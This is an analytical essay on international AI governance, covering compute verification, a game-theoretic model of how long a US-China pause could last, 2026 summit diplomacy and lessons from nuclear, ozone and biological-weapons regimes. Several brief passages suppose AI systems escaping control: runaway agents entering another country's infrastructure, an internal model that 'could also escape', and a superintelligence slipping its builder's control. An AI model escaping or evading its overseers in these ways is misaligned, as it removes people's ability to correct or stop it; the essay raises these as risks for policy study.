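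| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | A small, loyal group may keep the secret | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Outsiders can't easily check the evidence | In use for other purposes |

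Forecasts of how long the missing parts would take to put in place are fairly optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that some agreements could rely on existing hardware. It also concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the amount, location and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can check now or soon.

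But these are judgments about what engineers could build. Baker and colleagues warn that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors. They also distinguish checking compliance with a rule from choosing a good rule. Inspectors may prove that a country stayed below a FLOP limit without showing that its models are safe, especially as developers learn to do more with less compute.

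*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would track chips and enforce FLOP limits. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. This ban would keep the compute limits effective for longer, but a few researchers working on a new idea are much harder to find than a data centre.

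### Belfield's institutions and Plan A

One of the two institutions Belfield proposes to organise the checking is an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA. It would share the benefits of AI and monitor how well countries regulate their frontier labs. The agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and would test models before trying to inspect data centres.

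A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate with the agency, because only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry that gives every such chip a unique number. It would then add random audits and records of each sale, and later, features built into the chips.

This incentive would work best on countries that import their chips and have few alternatives. It is weaker for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States is home to the companies that design most of the world's AI chips, so a threat to cut off its imports would have little effect. China has restricted some American chips itself, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military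 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Belfield's plan could therefore stop frontier training from moving to a third country, but it wouldn't by itself make the United States or China accept inspections.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the plan starts with the United States and China agreeing in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035 at AI that matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

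According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an unsigned summary, Plan A would track 98.5% of chips. Developing the verification technology would take one to two years, and the plan assumes that countries would need about ten years to build up computing power that nobody can track. If those ten years run from the 2029 agreement, they end before the planned restart.

A target of 98.5% still leaves out a large number of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is 300,000, enough for eighteen clusters of 16,000 chips. How dangerous these chips are depends on whether they sit in thousands of small server rooms or in one government's hidden site, and the percentage is the same in either case.

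### A clock that runs during a pause

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* asks how long an agreement like Plan A could last if both countries stay free to break it. The model has a leading country and a follower. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up knowledge the leader has already developed. Its speed is

a + δ × G,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

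Suppose the leader stops. The follower copies quickly at first, but it has less left to copy as the gap closes, and its own slower research must do the rest. If a and δ stay constant, it catches up in

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, with u = δG / a.

If diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress when the leader stops, u is 4. Catching up then takes (5 × ln 5) / 4 ≈ 2 times the follower's original lag, so a six-month lead gives the leader about 12 months. Gan's full calibration lets research speed up over time but keeps the same two figures from the AI Futures Project: diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

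If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Returns to research diminish, so research capacity doubles only once a year. After two years, the follower has 16 times as much compute and four times the research capacity. If it secretly restarts then, it catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

Gan says agreements have a time limit because the leader's response window, the time it has to discover a breach and restart, shrinks even though both countries comply and the visible lead stays the same.

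### When an agreement pays for both sides

To find out when the window becomes too short, Gan gives each country the same four possible payoffs. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it restarts secretly and the other fails to respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, each country does better by restarting, no matter what the other does.

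Monitoring changes this. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, in findings per month. The chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating is no better than complying if

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which means that m must be at least 0.383 / w. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

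Monitoring also has a price, which Gan sets at 27m for each country. A country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will pay for at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings per month. An agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The two limits meet when

w = 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls to this critical window at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough inspection could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for it.

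| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.638 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.491 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.299 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.044 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.699 | No |

In Gan's example, the agreement can hold through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The example ends there because the time left in the planned 36-month pause is then shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement can start.

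A promise to do equal amounts of safety research also helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides, which moves the last date to month 25.5. But inspectors would have to confirm that the safety research was real, which they can't do by counting chips. The benefit survives only if this extra check raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

On these numbers, even the most favourable of these changes supports an agreement for little more than half of Plan A's five-year pause.

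### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the dates conditional and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Small changes to other inputs move the dates a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
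| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| A secret advance by the leader also gets easier as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

Because the window starts at 12 months and must be at least 6.89, no agreement could begin if a country needed more than about five months to act on a finding. The slow blacklisting of Megaspeed is discouraging. A government should be able to restart its own labs faster than it could build a legal case, but it would first have to decide that the evidence justified ending the treaty.

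Gan's standard of deterrence is also weak. Monitoring at the minimum level catches a secret programme in time in only 32% of cases. This deters cheating because the gamble is unattractive on average, but most governments would probably want better odds of detection before risking their security. At the start of the pause, a 90% chance of catching the follower in time requires ln 10 / 12, or 0.19 findings per month. At Gan's price this costs about 5.2, more than three times what either country gains, so neither would sign unless monitoring cost less than a third as much.

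Another doubtful assumption is that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes the paused frontier. In Gan's calibration, the leader would still reach the final milestone first, at month 39.6, even if it waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated. A brief lead matters greatly if the follower can use it to disable the leader's networks, but if only the final system counts, the follower has much less to gain from cheating, and how soon it could overtake the paused frontier matters less.

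The payoffs also assume less danger than the scenario Gan uses elsewhere. Greater danger makes a pause more valuable, but it can also make restarting the race too dangerous to use as a punishment. In Gan's scenario, a race at the start of a pause is so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the beginning, but each country gains so little from the pause that it won't pay for monitoring beyond the first few days.

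If we assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, a two-year mutual pause lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If we assume that both countries continue to the end, the same pause leaves it at 79%.

In Gan's model, the window shrinks because countries keep adding chips. A treaty that froze each country's stock would stop the window from shrinking. Inspectors could count new chips at the few factories that make them, which is easier than monitoring what millions of installed chips do. But ordinary customers use the same chips, so suppliers would lose most of their sales under a freeze.

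The other way to gain time is to slow the follower. Halving diffusion, for example by better protecting against theft, lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which roughly corresponds to chip controls, lengthens it to only 13.3 months. Export controls could therefore help an agreement slightly, although China would be unlikely to welcome them as part of one.

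Gan leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides are keeping, and repeated renewals, which might give both sides more reason to cooperate. Racing also remains an equilibrium even when an agreement is possible. I would therefore take the dates less seriously than the general pattern that a long pause needs monitoring that improves every year.

### When inspection is itself a danger

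The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns enough to confirm what a data centre is running may also learn where to attack it or how to steal the model.

Gan acknowledges that the model's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the danger that inspections leak secrets. In the basic example, monitoring costs 27 per unit, and no agreement can start if it costs more than 47. Governments would therefore refuse if they thought the exposure added three quarters to the cost of inspections. Inspections that revealed to the follower how the leader's models work would also speed up diffusion and shorten the response window they were meant to protect.

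The technical solution is to let inspectors learn whether a country has complied and almost nothing else. In the schemes that Baker and colleagues describe, the sensitive data stays inside secured equipment that both sides have examined, and the equipment reports only whether the declared work matches the evidence. Secrets are easier to protect when verifying AI than when verifying missiles, because a computer can check a calculation without showing it to anyone. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, outlines a system of this kind that engineers could add to existing data centres. Harack expects research to reduce the costs and security concerns.

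This answers part of the objection. Equipment can protect a model's parameters, but the people who install it would still see the building, and each side would suspect the other of tampering with the devices. Beijing has already questioned Nvidia over alleged backdoors. Baker and colleagues also see a danger in devices that can also shut chips down, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

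Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* rejects the description of Plan A's checks as "trustless". The two governments would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change. I think this is right. Gan's clock is an example, because both countries can comply fully and still reach a date when the agreement's burdens outweigh its benefits.

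### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. After their Washington summit in September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

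InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The two governments also differed on what to call the technology. Washington calls it "super intelligence", and Beijing said only that it respected this wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The name hardly matters for a conversation, but inspectors would need both governments to define "covered chip" and "training run" the same way.

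A working channel would still be useful. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who described a case in which runaway AI agents from one country enter sensitive infrastructure in the other. Neither government now has a clear way to show that such an intrusion isn't a deliberate attack. A channel could also help resolve the false alarms that Gan's model omits, but it would not help either side find a secret training run.

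Right after the summit, Trump ruled out the main elements of a verified pause. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. He said of sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is a simple form of the transparency objection, made by the leader of the country that believes it has more to lose. Epoch AI estimates a shorter lead, and a government that overestimates its lead will also overestimate how long it has to respond to cheating.

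According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed at the November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. China's state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions limits on training, chip declarations or inspections. Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their lead, and the administration had tightened its chip rules that same week.

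The military promise is the most specific one the two governments made, but it is especially hard to check. Harack found that detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles, whereas rules on data centres look feasible. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but confirming that a human makes the decision would mean examining a drone's software and its chain of command, which no military is likely to permit.

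Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump found it easier to allow talks because he was confident in the American lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Washington to use those talks to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Preparing these measures would not commit either side to a pause, and could begin with shared tests of seals, meters and network taps on a cluster that contains no secrets.

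## Whether a safety regime can last without control of a key material

Washington and Beijing have promised that humans will take part in military decisions involving AI, but neither can inspect the other's data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 without inspections, and the Soviet Union broke the ban on a huge scale. Regimes for nuclear power, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons have done much better. In each, somebody could shut down or withhold something physical that the dangerous activity needed, as a government might do with AI chips.

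### Reactor operators who inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain how this changed the industry. Each utility had kept largely to itself before the accident, but afterwards they understood that one badly run plant could ruin all of them.

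The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, examined each plant every two years. INPO's president then gathered the heads of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer charged less for plants with good grades and would probably have dropped any utility that left INPO, though none ever did.

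The most famous success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also shows its limits. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut, an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several executives lost their jobs. INPO had supplied much of the knowledge and pressure, but it could not have ordered the plant to close. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, confirmed that INPO had no legal authority over utilities.

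Self-policing has a poor record when no regulator backs it. The oil-spill commission cites a 2004 programme that let the largest American investment banks assess their own risks. The official in charge ended it as a failure in 2008, after the banks misjudged the housing market.

AI labs would find INPO hard to copy. American utilities run a few well-known reactor designs at fixed sites, and most do not compete for the same customers. A lab that lent its engineers to inspect a rival would expose each company's secrets to the other. INPO also kept its reports from the public, which helped utilities to be candid. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC issued no public notice of a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

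Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. But *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April. Several of the others said they might join later. The NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections, so INPO's success may be weakening the regulator it depends on.

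### A weapons ban without inspections

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and Britain then proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. American and Soviet negotiators removed two important parts of the British draft, on-site inspection and a ban on research, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

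The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. Some could make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. In October 1989 the director of one site defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to stop the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the same officials in charge. Three military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014.

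In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American agencies fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research, including claims that a secret programme continued after 1969. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that these stories had not influenced the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. They may have led Soviet officials to make more anthrax, according to a history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that claim. If Leitenberg is right about the decision to violate the treaty, honest signals from Washington would not have been enough to make Moscow comply.

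The norm against biological weapons survived. No state now says it has or wants them, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an encyclopedia article. By Krasner's reasoning about diplomats, the Soviet Union damaged the norm less by hiding its programme than it would have by defending it, although a secret stock of anthrax can kill as many people as a declared one.

The material for biological weapons would have been difficult to control, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from a tiny sample, using equipment that vaccine makers also use. AI chips can't be grown this way, so inspectors can count them as they never could count bacteria. The parameters of a trained model are more like bacteria, since one stolen copy is enough to make any number of others.

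### A trade ban that members never had to use

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few chemical companies made most of them. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that an effective environmental treaty must attract members, make them comply and require a real change in behaviour, all at once. A treaty can easily achieve one or two of these by giving up another. Almost every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, for example, but the convention did not require any of them to cut emissions.

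The Montreal Protocol achieved all three largely through trade. It barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The threat of this ban was credible because enforcing it would benefit members, by keeping production from moving to countries that had not joined. Members never had to impose the ban, because the threat persuaded countries to join. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

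DuPont, one of the largest CFC producers, told Congress in 1987 that the science about the danger of CFCs was inconclusive, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. But the companies that made CFCs were in the best position to make the replacements, and the treaty created a market for those replacements. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, calls the protocol a "best-case scenario" for these companies and credits much of its success to the profits it offered them. AI has no equivalent, because a limit on training would cost Nvidia sales without giving it a safer product to sell.

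Cheating on CFCs also leaves traces in the air. In 2018, scientists found from atmospheric measurements that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had unexpectedly risen. The treaty's members took up the problem that summer, and the ozone layer was still on course to recover by mid-century, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The atmosphere is not following protocol*. A secret training run leaves no such trace measurable from another continent.

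Barrett contrasts Montreal with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which relied on offenders to punish themselves. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to join it, or fail to comply again. Labs' safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because the company that breaks a rule also decides what the next version of its framework will require.

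### Two rivals who controlled the nuclear trade

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the IAEA. Exporting states added controls on supply after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Their club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had 48 members by 2023 (Reitmann 2023, *Reforming the 'London Club'*). Its founders included nearly every state that could build a bomb from scratch. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the group throughout the Cold War.

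More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine now have them. Supplier controls explain only part of that gap. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2015 that widespread non-proliferation required the superpowers to work together to coerce some states, which was feasible only because most others complied voluntarily as part of a broader bargain.

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) gives more weight to supply. It argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends on sellers, buyers, and "thwarters", states that try to block sales, and that without a cartel, more sellers enter the market and compete for customers. The existing cartel, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has never included every supplier. *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* (McGoldrick) identifies transfers by two non-members, Pakistan and North Korea, as a threat to the group's effectiveness.

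The superpowers cooperated because both already had the bomb and neither wanted others to get it. Their club did not limit their own arsenals, so it is a good precedent for an agreement between the United States and China to keep the most dangerous AI from other countries, but a poor one for an agreement to restrain each other. China also has much less to contribute to a cartel because it makes only a small share of the world's AI chips. By Gheorghe's reasoning, a cartel without China would give Huawei a reason to sell to the countries the cartel excluded.

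| Regime | Shared belief | Institution | Control of material | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power safety in the US | One accident could ruin every utility | INPO, backed by the NRC | The NRC could shut a reactor | Well since 1979, though most of the newest companies have yet to join |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons are illegitimate | A treaty without inspections | Almost none, because agents are easy to grow | The norm survived, but the Soviet Union cheated for two decades |
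| Montreal Protocol | CFCs destroy the ozone layer; some producers doubted it at first | A treaty with funding and rules that members could tighten | Limits on production and trade | Very well; CFC use fell by almost 95% |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | More nuclear states would make everyone less safe | The treaty, the IAEA and the suppliers' club | Export controls and inspections of nuclear material | Fairly well; nine states have the bomb |

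The four cases in the table can show that a regime without control of the key material is fragile against a determined state, but they can't show that control would have saved it. The biological weapons treaty lacked both inspections and control of materials, so we can't tell from its failure which it needed more. In the other cases, much else helped besides control of the material. CFC makers had something else to sell, and most countries never tried hard to get nuclear weapons.

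### How beliefs, institutions and hardware affect one another

Hardware controls can serve different ends, depending on what governments fear. The United States uses its chip rules to hold back China, but it could use many of the same controls for safety if its fears changed.

Nobody has to act on a belief until an institution requires it. California imposed such a requirement when it made labs follow the safety frameworks they publish. Institutions also direct how suppliers use their power over labs, as the Commerce Department did with its November rule on remote access. They can sometimes do this without legal authority, as when the White House helped bring Jensen Huang back to Nvidia.

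Institutions can measure the computing power used to train a model, as the EU does with its compute threshold, and can withhold hardware from a company that ignores a fine. However, chip controls aimed at China make Beijing more suspicious of American safety proposals, which weakens the shared belief that an agreement would need.

A shock can alter all three supports at once. The Hugging Face attack made warnings about AI agents more believable, led California to sue, and caused OpenAI to limit what ran on its own computers. A change of government can be just as important, as when President Trump revoked the order that required labs to report large training runs. A regime that relies on one support is more exposed than one with several, but the supports are not fully independent, because an election that puts a sceptic in charge can weaken the law and redirect the chip controls at the same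 time.

### Liability and insurance

If governments cannot control compute, they might make labs pay for the harm they cause. Like a fine, liability is weak against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion runs a 0.5% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

0.005 × $10 trillion = $50 billion a year,

but the lab expects to lose only

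0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion a year.

A precaution that cost $10 billion a year and halved the risk would save society $25 billion but the lab only $1.25 billion, so a lab that cared only about money would not take it.

The nuclear industry's insurance pool suggests a way to improve these incentives. The Price-Anderson Act limits each operator's liability but makes all operators contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that utilities created INPO after Three Mile Island because they realised they were in effect insuring one another. A similar pool would make each AI lab pay for part of its rivals' accidents, which would give it a reason to inspect those rivals. This would reduce the neglect of shared hazard in Gan's model, though the pool would still be far too small to cover a global catastrophe.

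Insurers would also need a way to enforce their conditions. A reactor owner needs insurance to keep its licence. For AI, a government would have to ban uninsured large training runs, then find anyone who ignored the ban. The easiest way would be to make cloud companies check for an insurance policy before they rent out thousands of chips. Insurance could therefore work without chip export controls, but it would probably still rely on data centres.

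### Access to markets and public contracts

A government can bar careless labs from selling to its citizens, or refuse to buy from them itself. The EU already has the power to block sales, and Hassabis has proposed eventually requiring tests before frontier models can be sold in the United States. The Montreal Protocol shows how effective the threat of exclusion can be when it is credible and the market is large.

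The threat of trade sanctions is weaker for AI. Barrett points out that sanctions usually become less credible as they become more severe, and banning a model would hurt the businesses that rely on it. A sales ban also does little about a model that a lab uses only internally, or one whose weights anyone can download.

A government can withdraw public contracts more easily than market access, because it needs no new law to choose another supplier. But contracts influence only labs that want the work, and a defence ministry may care more about having the most capable model than about how the lab tested it. Neither market access nor public contracts gives a government influence over data centres, unless it rents out its own computing power or makes safety a condition of data centre permits.

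### Staff who refuse to work

Labs depend on a small number of people with rare skills. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. It agreed within days. In theory, employees could use the same power to stop a dangerous training run without any control over hardware.

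In 2023, OpenAI employees used the threat of quitting to bring back their chief executive, which shows that staff have power but not that they will use it for safety. Their threat was strong because Microsoft had offered them jobs and had plenty of computing power. Employees who refused to build a dangerous model would have to trust that their replacements would refuse too. The July 2026 pacing letter from employees did not commit anyone to stop working.

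Staff are probably more useful as a source of information. One scientist who defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme told the West a great deal about it, but by then it had been breaking the treaty for more than 14 years. Even this check may weaken as AI takes over more research, because a lab will need the cooperation of fewer people.

### Threats of sabotage

States could also threaten to wreck one another's most dangerous projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival's project may threaten a state whether the rival controls the resulting superintelligence or loses control of it. The state would therefore disrupt the project, first with covert operations that spoil training and, in the extreme, with strikes on data centres.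 If every government expects this response, none would try to gain a monopoly.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They recommend that governments keep it stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting others see what happens inside them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats sabotage as a possible default and extends it to attacks on the chip supply chain. It claims only that the consequences are "hopefully large enough" to keep states from breaking the norms.

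That caution is reasonable because a training run that will produce a dangerous model may look like any other, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects among the open-ended "wicked" problems that technical fixes cannot solve. States will attack harmless projects if they set the threshold too low, and may act too late if they set it too high.

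The threat may also be hard to believe. The same paper notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government that was unwilling to risk war then might also be unwilling to risk it over a data centre. A cyberattack carries less risk of war, but a lab with saved copies of its model could repair the damage and continue.

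Sabotage is a violent form of compute control, since its main targets are data centres and the supply of chips. It works best when training needs a few enormous sites. As smaller clusters become able to train the same models, attackers will have to find more targets, some of them in ordinary commercial buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to track chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and hostile small states.

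### Labs in one country

The argument that compute control is necessary for labs under one government is that, without help from cloud companies, the government would often act only after the harm was done. A lab can harm others with an internal model before a court hears about it, and a new company can train a dangerous model before regulators know it exists. The cloud company that rents out the chips knows early on who its large customers are and can cut one off within minutes.

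Opponents of this view reply that a government already has power over the company and the people who run it. It could license frontier labs as it licenses reactor operators, place evaluators inside them, and imprison executives who lie to inspectors. These rules would still work if a lab found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, whereas a compute limit mainly delays labs until they find such a method.

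The disagreement is mainly about whether regulators will know every developer that can build dangerous models. If only a handful of large companies can, a government can supervise them directly, but if hundreds can, it will need suppliers' records to find them.

### Labs in allied countries

A lab that dislikes one country's rules might move its training to another. Allied governments compete for data centres and the jobs they bring, so each has a reason to be lenient. The United States and the few allies that make chips and chipmaking machines could prevent this by supplying only countries with adequate rules, as Belfield proposed. On this argument, controlling the supply of chips is the only way to constrain a lab before it has trained the model.

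The alternative to controlling chips is to follow the model of the Montreal Protocol. If the United States and the EU refused to buy from labs in lenient countries and helped poorer allies pay for testing, those countries would have little to gain by staying out. A government that sheltered a reckless lab would also risk the trade and defence ties it depends on, as well as its AI industry. This approach would work even if chips became cheap and widely available.

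The two arguments differ on whether the danger comes from the models labs sell or from how labs use models internally. CFC makers earned money from CFCs only by selling them, but a lab can profit from a model it never sells, for example by using it to speed up its own research. Such a model could also escape. If unsold models are the main danger, a ban on sales comes too late to prevent the harm.

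### Rival states

The Soviet programme is the best evidence that rivals need something to count. American and British leaders could ask Gorbachev for the truth but could not make him tell it. An agreement with nothing to count would last only as long as neither side wanted to cheat. Chips and data centres are among the few parts of frontier AI that foreign inspectors could check without learning a model's secrets. Counting them would not guarantee that an agreement lasts, since even a verified pause becomes harder to sustain over time in Gan's model.

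A safety regime could last without control of a key material if governments did not want to break it. The United States gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty and without knowing whether the Soviet Union would follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down when the hazard is high enough, even if its rival keeps racing. If both governments expected a superintelligence to escape its builder's control, each could restrain itself without checking on the other.

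Without control of a key material, whether a safety regime lasts depends on whether governments think they could win the race and survive. Soviet leaders evidently believed biological weapons would be useful in a war, whatever Washington thought of them. After the September summit, Trump spoke of the American lead in AI as an advantage to protect, and Beijing is trying hard to catch up. As long as either government believes it could control a superintelligence and use it to dominate the other, a promise without inspections would give the more cautious side very little protection.
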